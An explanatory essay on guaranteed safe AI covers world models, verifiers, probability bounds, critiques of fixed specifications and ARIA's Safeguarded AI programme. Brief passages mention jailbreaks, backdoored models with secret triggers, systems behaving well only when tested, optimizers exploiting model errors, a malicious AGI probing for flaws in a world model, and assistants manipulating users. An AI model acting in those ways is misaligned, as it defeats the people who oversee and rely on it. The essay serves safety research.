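A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory outside the areas meant for that purpose. People agree far more about the value of memory safety than about fairness. Some phone owners exploit memory errors to escape a manufacturer's restrictions, but hardly anyone wants such errors in a hospital's software or their own bank's. A bank and its customers can accept the same specification, while Northpointe and ProPublica could not agree on a definition of bias even with the same data.

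Unlike COMPAS and the hospital score, memory safety also requires no proxy, because the proof is about memory addresses and an overflow is a write to a wrong address.

Engineers can also make hardware fit the model that a proof relies on. A manufacturer designs a processor to follow its published standard and rejects chips that do not. The fit is imperfect, because rapid, repeated access to one row of a memory chip can change the contents of neighbouring rows, which a proof about software normally assumes cannot happen. Developers of a system for assessing welfare applicants cannot similarly make the applicants match its training data.

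A memory-safety theorem covers every permitted input, including any an attacker chooses. Error rates describe a particular population and can change when that population changes, as it did in Amsterdam. The same applies to Meta's limit on variance, so the company has to keep measuring variance for each new advertisement.

Some fairness properties are as easy to prove as memory safety. An engineer could verify that a welfare model never reads an applicant's gender, and the theorem would hold for every applicant. But the proof would not guarantee equal treatment. The first version of Smart Check, a welfare model, was biased against men even though it did not use gender.

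## Guaranteed safe AI: proving safety relative to a model of the world

A proof that an AI system will not cause a blackout or an epidemic would need a model of the weather or of human cells. Unlike processors, neither was built to match a model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for such proofs. Their 15 co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, who had worked on the off-switch game.

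### Three components

Take an invented example, an AI controller that tells power stations on a national grid when to produce more or less. The framework asks its developers for three things:

- A world model describes what may happen after each action, given how demand, weather and equipment behave.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. For example, the grid's frequency must stay within half a hertz of 50.
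- A verifier calculates how well the controller meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on how badly it can fail.

In the formal version, a policy π is the controller's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ gives each policy and model a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the frequency stays within its limits. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. A typical guarantee therefore has this form:

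If the world behaves as *m* describes, π meets the specification with probability at least 1 − δ.

The model returns a set of distributions because engineers may not know the probabilities. They can say that demand will be between 20 and 40 gigawatts, and the verifier must then allow for every possibility in that range.

The definition also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The verifier cannot check this boundary premise because it examines only what the model contains.

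Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives examples from each scale.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: a model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: a pool of human judges | 4: formal logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
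| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

Level 5, the top of the first scale, uses no world model because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, developers can stop the search at any time and know how much it has not covered. A single system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

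The verifier can check each action the AI proposes before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand the neural network that proposed it.

### Why testing falls short

Developers mostly assess today's models with tests and red teams, people who try to make a model misbehave. These methods can find faults but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it receives a secret trigger and is practically impossible to find without knowing that trigger. A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

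Very low failure rates are also hard to demonstrate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once per million miles. This inference is generous, since a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without failing. To be 95 percent confident that a grid controller causes a blackout less than once in a million years, engineers would have to watch it run for about three million years without one. Such estimates also assume that conditions stay the same, but human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

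A theorem can establish such small probabilities because it covers cases nobody has observed. But it assumes the model is accurate, and the evidence for that still comes from observation.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already made the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. People can also check a proof easily without trusting its author, so even a hostile AI could supply one. They envisage chips that run a program only if it carries a proof of compliance, and drones and DNA synthesis machines that operate only with a proof of safety.

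This argument depends on what "impossible" means. A theorem shows that something cannot happen in a model, but attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to the hardware, and they believe people can precisely model physical, digital and even social systems. They demand proof because a malicious AGI would very likely find any weakness the designers had not ruled out. But the same AGI could search for places where the model is wrong.

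### How much of the risk the proof covers

Suppose engineers prove that, if their model is right, the grid controller has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout in the coming year. They also judge that the model has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. In the worst case, a wrong model always leads to a blackout, so the overall chance is at most

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.01000099,

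or about 1 percent. Only about one ten-thousandth of this comes from the risk that the proof limits. If the engineers improved the proof from one in a million to one in a billion, the bound would still be 1 percent. If they halved their doubt about the model, the bound would halve too.

The true risk may be much lower, because a wrong model need not lead to a blackout. But even if it did so only one time in a hundred, model error would contribute a risk of 0.01 percent, a hundred times the limit in the proof.

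Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for longer periods. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If the grid model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong each year, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90 percent over ten years and 61 percent over fifty. The guarantee therefore reflects doubts about the model, but someone has to estimate ε because it can't be proved.

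The engineers can reduce the doubt by making the model more conservative. Suppose they allow for demand between 15 and 50 gigawatts instead of 20 to 40, and this lowers the chance that the model is wrong from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The controller now has to handle harder cases, so the best limit they can prove might rise from one in a million to one in 2,000. The overall bound still improves, from 1 percent to about 0.15 percent. This strategy only works up to a point, because if the model allows anything to happen, the engineers can prove nothing useful.

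Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup controller when they diverge. The backup is essential because switching off the controller of a moving car or a power grid is itself dangerous. If the monitor and backup prevented nine in ten of the blackouts that a wrong model would cause, the original bound would fall to about 0.1 percent, but that success rate would also be an estimate that needs justification.

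A single error rate can also understate the risk, because the controller looks for the best plan. Suppose the model leaves out heat damage to one type of cable and therefore misjudges one plan in 10,000. A controller that picked plans at random would rarely choose a misjudged one. But plans that overload those cables score well in the model. If the controller compares 100,000 plans, about ten of them misjudged, it may well choose one of the ten, and the verifier will approve it. Reward models with a small average error have the same weakness.

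### Can anyone build the model?

Biology is the hardest test of the proposal. To prove that a new DNA sequence is safe for humans, researchers would have to know everything it might do in a body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, which are more complicated, and a disease can take years to develop. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed measurements of the body to start from.

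The problem is milder for machines. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proofs ruled out certain faults in the program, but not a torn parachute or a broken transistor.

Designers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by proving a narrower claim. A biosafety board could keep a list of permitted sequences, and engineers could try to prove that a synthesis machine makes nothing else. That proof would concern only the machine, so it would need no model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine might still make a newly designed pathogen, while a machine restricted to a permitted list could not make a new medicine until the board had reviewed it. Either way, people decide what counts as dangerous, and the proof shows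 only that the machine stays within the limits they set.

Another approach still uses a biological model but requires fewer predictions from it. A virus has to enter a person's cells to infect them, so if researchers could show that none of a virus's proteins lets it enter any human cell, they could rule out infection without predicting the course of a disease. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells, but that would not break the safety guarantee. However, it would miss a toxin that damages cells from outside, so the developer could promise protection from infection but not from harm in general.

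Narrow specifications can also leave out something important. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a computer can meet this specification and still let in a thief who has tricked an employee into revealing a password, because the specification uses valid credentials as a proxy for the person.

### Moving the problem

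Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one approach among several and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it. One objection is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to analyze. This objection applies to proofs about the network itself, but much less to a verifier that checks each proposed action.

A more serious objection is that the framework has "just moved [the safety problem] around a bit" without solving it. Developers must convince everyone that the world model is accurate enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem.

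Moving the problem from the AI system to a model of the world is progress if the model is easier to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing it well. Similarly, engineers may find it easier to describe how electricity flows through a grid than to understand a neural network that controls the grid. They can compare the description with measurements, and other experts can challenge it.

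A chatbot is a less promising case, because its effects depend on what people do with its answers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting it. For a car, engineers could assume that a pedestrian may step in any direction at up to a certain speed, and prove that the car can always stop in time, though it might have to drive very slowly. For a chatbot, the range would have to include people who misuse harmless information, so hardly any useful answer would be provably safe.

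Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the complaint that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can dispute a written assumption, but writing an assumption down does not make it more likely to be true.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to understand the world only well enough for one plan to work, whereas the verifier's model has to be right about every plan it approves. The attacker's knowledge might also be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody could audit.

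Supporters of guaranteed safe AI argue that guarantees are necessary because general-purpose AI may become extremely dangerous, but their most practical examples are machines with narrow tasks. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people would settle for narrow tools, because hand-written software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

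### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model would not specify which outcomes are harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. A simpler proxy would be subject to Goodhart's law.

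Unlike an open-ended goal, a safety specification has the advantage that a system can satisfy it completely. Once the frequency is within its limits, moving it closer to 50 hertz does not satisfy the specification any better. Designers can also specify the behaviour of a whole system when they cannot specify its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian.

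#### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed specification of human values can keep an increasingly capable and autonomous AI aligned. The argument combines three problems:

- Hume's Law applies to records of people's choices. Someone may pick an answer out of conviction, on a whim or by misunderstanding the question, and the record is the same.
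- Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held. In that case, no single scale can rank every outcome correctly.
- An AI system changes the world in which people wrote its specification. "Transparency" might originally have meant giving clear explanations. Once a system can write clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer, the word has two meanings, and the old specification does not distinguish them.

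Spizzirri argues that the usual remedy for each problem runs into another problem. Developers can collect more data about people's choices, but the data will reflect conflicting values. They can keep several objectives instead of one, but facts alone cannot determine how to weigh them, and the meaning of the objectives may change.

These problems are serious for a system that is supposed to learn everything people value, but less so for a limit on harm. The engineers who specify the grid's frequency assume that blackouts are bad rather than inferring it from anyone's behaviour, and hardly anyone objects. People who rank liberty and equality differently can still agree that a machine should not make smallpox, because a specification that rules out a few outcomes does not have to rank the rest. A frequency of 50 hertz will also mean the same in ten years, although keeping to it may no longer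 be enough to prevent blackouts.

Spizzirri largely accepts this distinction and says that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool with a specific task and outside monitoring. Spizzirri also acknowledges that the argument proves only that the known remedies undermine one another, not that every fixed specification must fail.

For more autonomous systems, it proposes a specification that people keep revising. If the system is verified, every revision requires a new proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a limited period, which would suit this proposal because engineers could update the specification before each renewal. But a system that influences people might also influence how they revise its specification. In another of Spizzirri's examples, users consent because an assistant has cultivated their trust.

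#### Ranking harms

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, take the opposite approach and write moral values as explicit rules that a program can check. They want to use the results both to choose actions and to train the AI. Each rule has a priority, and an action either violates it or does not. To compare two actions, the program starts at the highest priority and moves down until it reaches a level where one action has fewer violations, and it prefers that action.

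In the example, an attacker asks where someone is. The program chooses to lie because a truthful answer would violate "protection of life", which has priority 100, while a lie violates "truthfulness", which has priority 50. Nobody had to write an exception for lies that save lives. If two actions violate the same rules, the program reports that it cannot decide, and a person can step in.

The method makes moral assumptions easy to inspect, so problems in the published example are quick to find. In that example, non-discrimination is a strict rule and protection of life is not. The program therefore rejects any discriminatory action if another action violates no strict rule. If the only way to evacuate a burning building in time involved a discriminatory criterion, the program would leave everyone inside.

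It also does not count the people affected. Suppose one action endangers one person and involves a lie, while another endangers a thousand people and involves no lie. Each counts as one violation of protection of life. If the actions are otherwise equal, the program breaks the tie on truthfulness and chooses the one that endangers a thousand people.

Drechsler and Plump present their rules as an illustration, not as the correct ethics, and they mention refinements that would account for the size of a risk. A developer could also make protecting life a strict rule. Both actions in the fire would then break a strict rule, so the ordinary priorities would apply and the program would evacuate the building. But a proof that the program follows its rules would be valid both before and after that change, so it could not have revealed the mistake.

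The program also depends on labels from outside it. In Drechsler and Plump's example, an assistant uses misleading emotional pressure to steer a user. The program will reject this behaviour only if something else has already labelled it "manipulation". If a language model supplies the labels and misses one manipulative message in fifty, the program will treat that message as harmless, and its proof will still be correct. Drechsler and Plump accept that any guarantee is relative to the specification and the world model.

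### ARIA changes course

The largest public attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine UK teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for the programme (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

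In November 2025, ARIA dropped a central part of the plan, which was to give a team £18 million to develop the specialised machine learning that the gatekeeper workflow would need. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected, and that many of the abilities ARIA had meant to pay for would probably soon arrive anyway. The agency moved the money into open-source tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

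Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly connect over the internet instead of dedicated wires, and AI enables more people to attack them. He said he was concentrating on such uses because the programme had to make a difference sooner and because feedback comes much faster in information technology. He also wanted tools that would let people oversee AI systems during long research tasks.

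ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason: the agency had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than giving people a general-purpose chatbot, but rapid progress had since refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

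After taking over as director, Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 framework, published a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The plan cites the earlier American project that protected a helicopter with verified software, and Ammann expects AI to reduce the labour that such proofs require. Energy, transport and medical devices are later goals.

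Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified components, and £2 million to £3 million for a red team to attack those components. By October, ARIA was funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call that now accepts applications at any time.

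#### Attainable, or only sooner?

ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the pace of AI, the urgency of cyber defence and the speed of feedback. It did not cite a failed attempt to model a grid or a supply chain, so its reasons do not support reading the change as an admission that guarantees work for software but not for the physical world. The cyber-physical projects already under way were to run to their planned end, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

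However, results come sooner in software partly for the same reasons that guarantees are easier there. Engineers can run a verified firewall against millions of attacks, find a wrong assumption and correct it within days. Someone modelling a power grid may wait years for a rare storm to expose an error. The choice of cybersecurity is therefore weak evidence about where guarantees are attainable, because it fits both the view that physical guarantees are out of reach and the view that they merely take longer.

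Open availability raises a different problem. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that someone has put behind it. If anyone can download a dangerous model, a proof about the guarded copy does not cover the others. Better physics in the world model would not fix this failure of the boundary premise. Verified defences avoid part of the problem, because a firewall that blocks every forbidden connection does so whether or not the attacker's AI is behind a gatekeeper.

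Formal verification in cybersecurity also requires judgement. Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann expects specifications and assumptions to need careful human scrutiny as AI takes over more of the proving. Someone who did not carry out the verification also needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system they are using. In Ammann's plan, this is an open problem, as is how to choose specifications that the people affected would accept.
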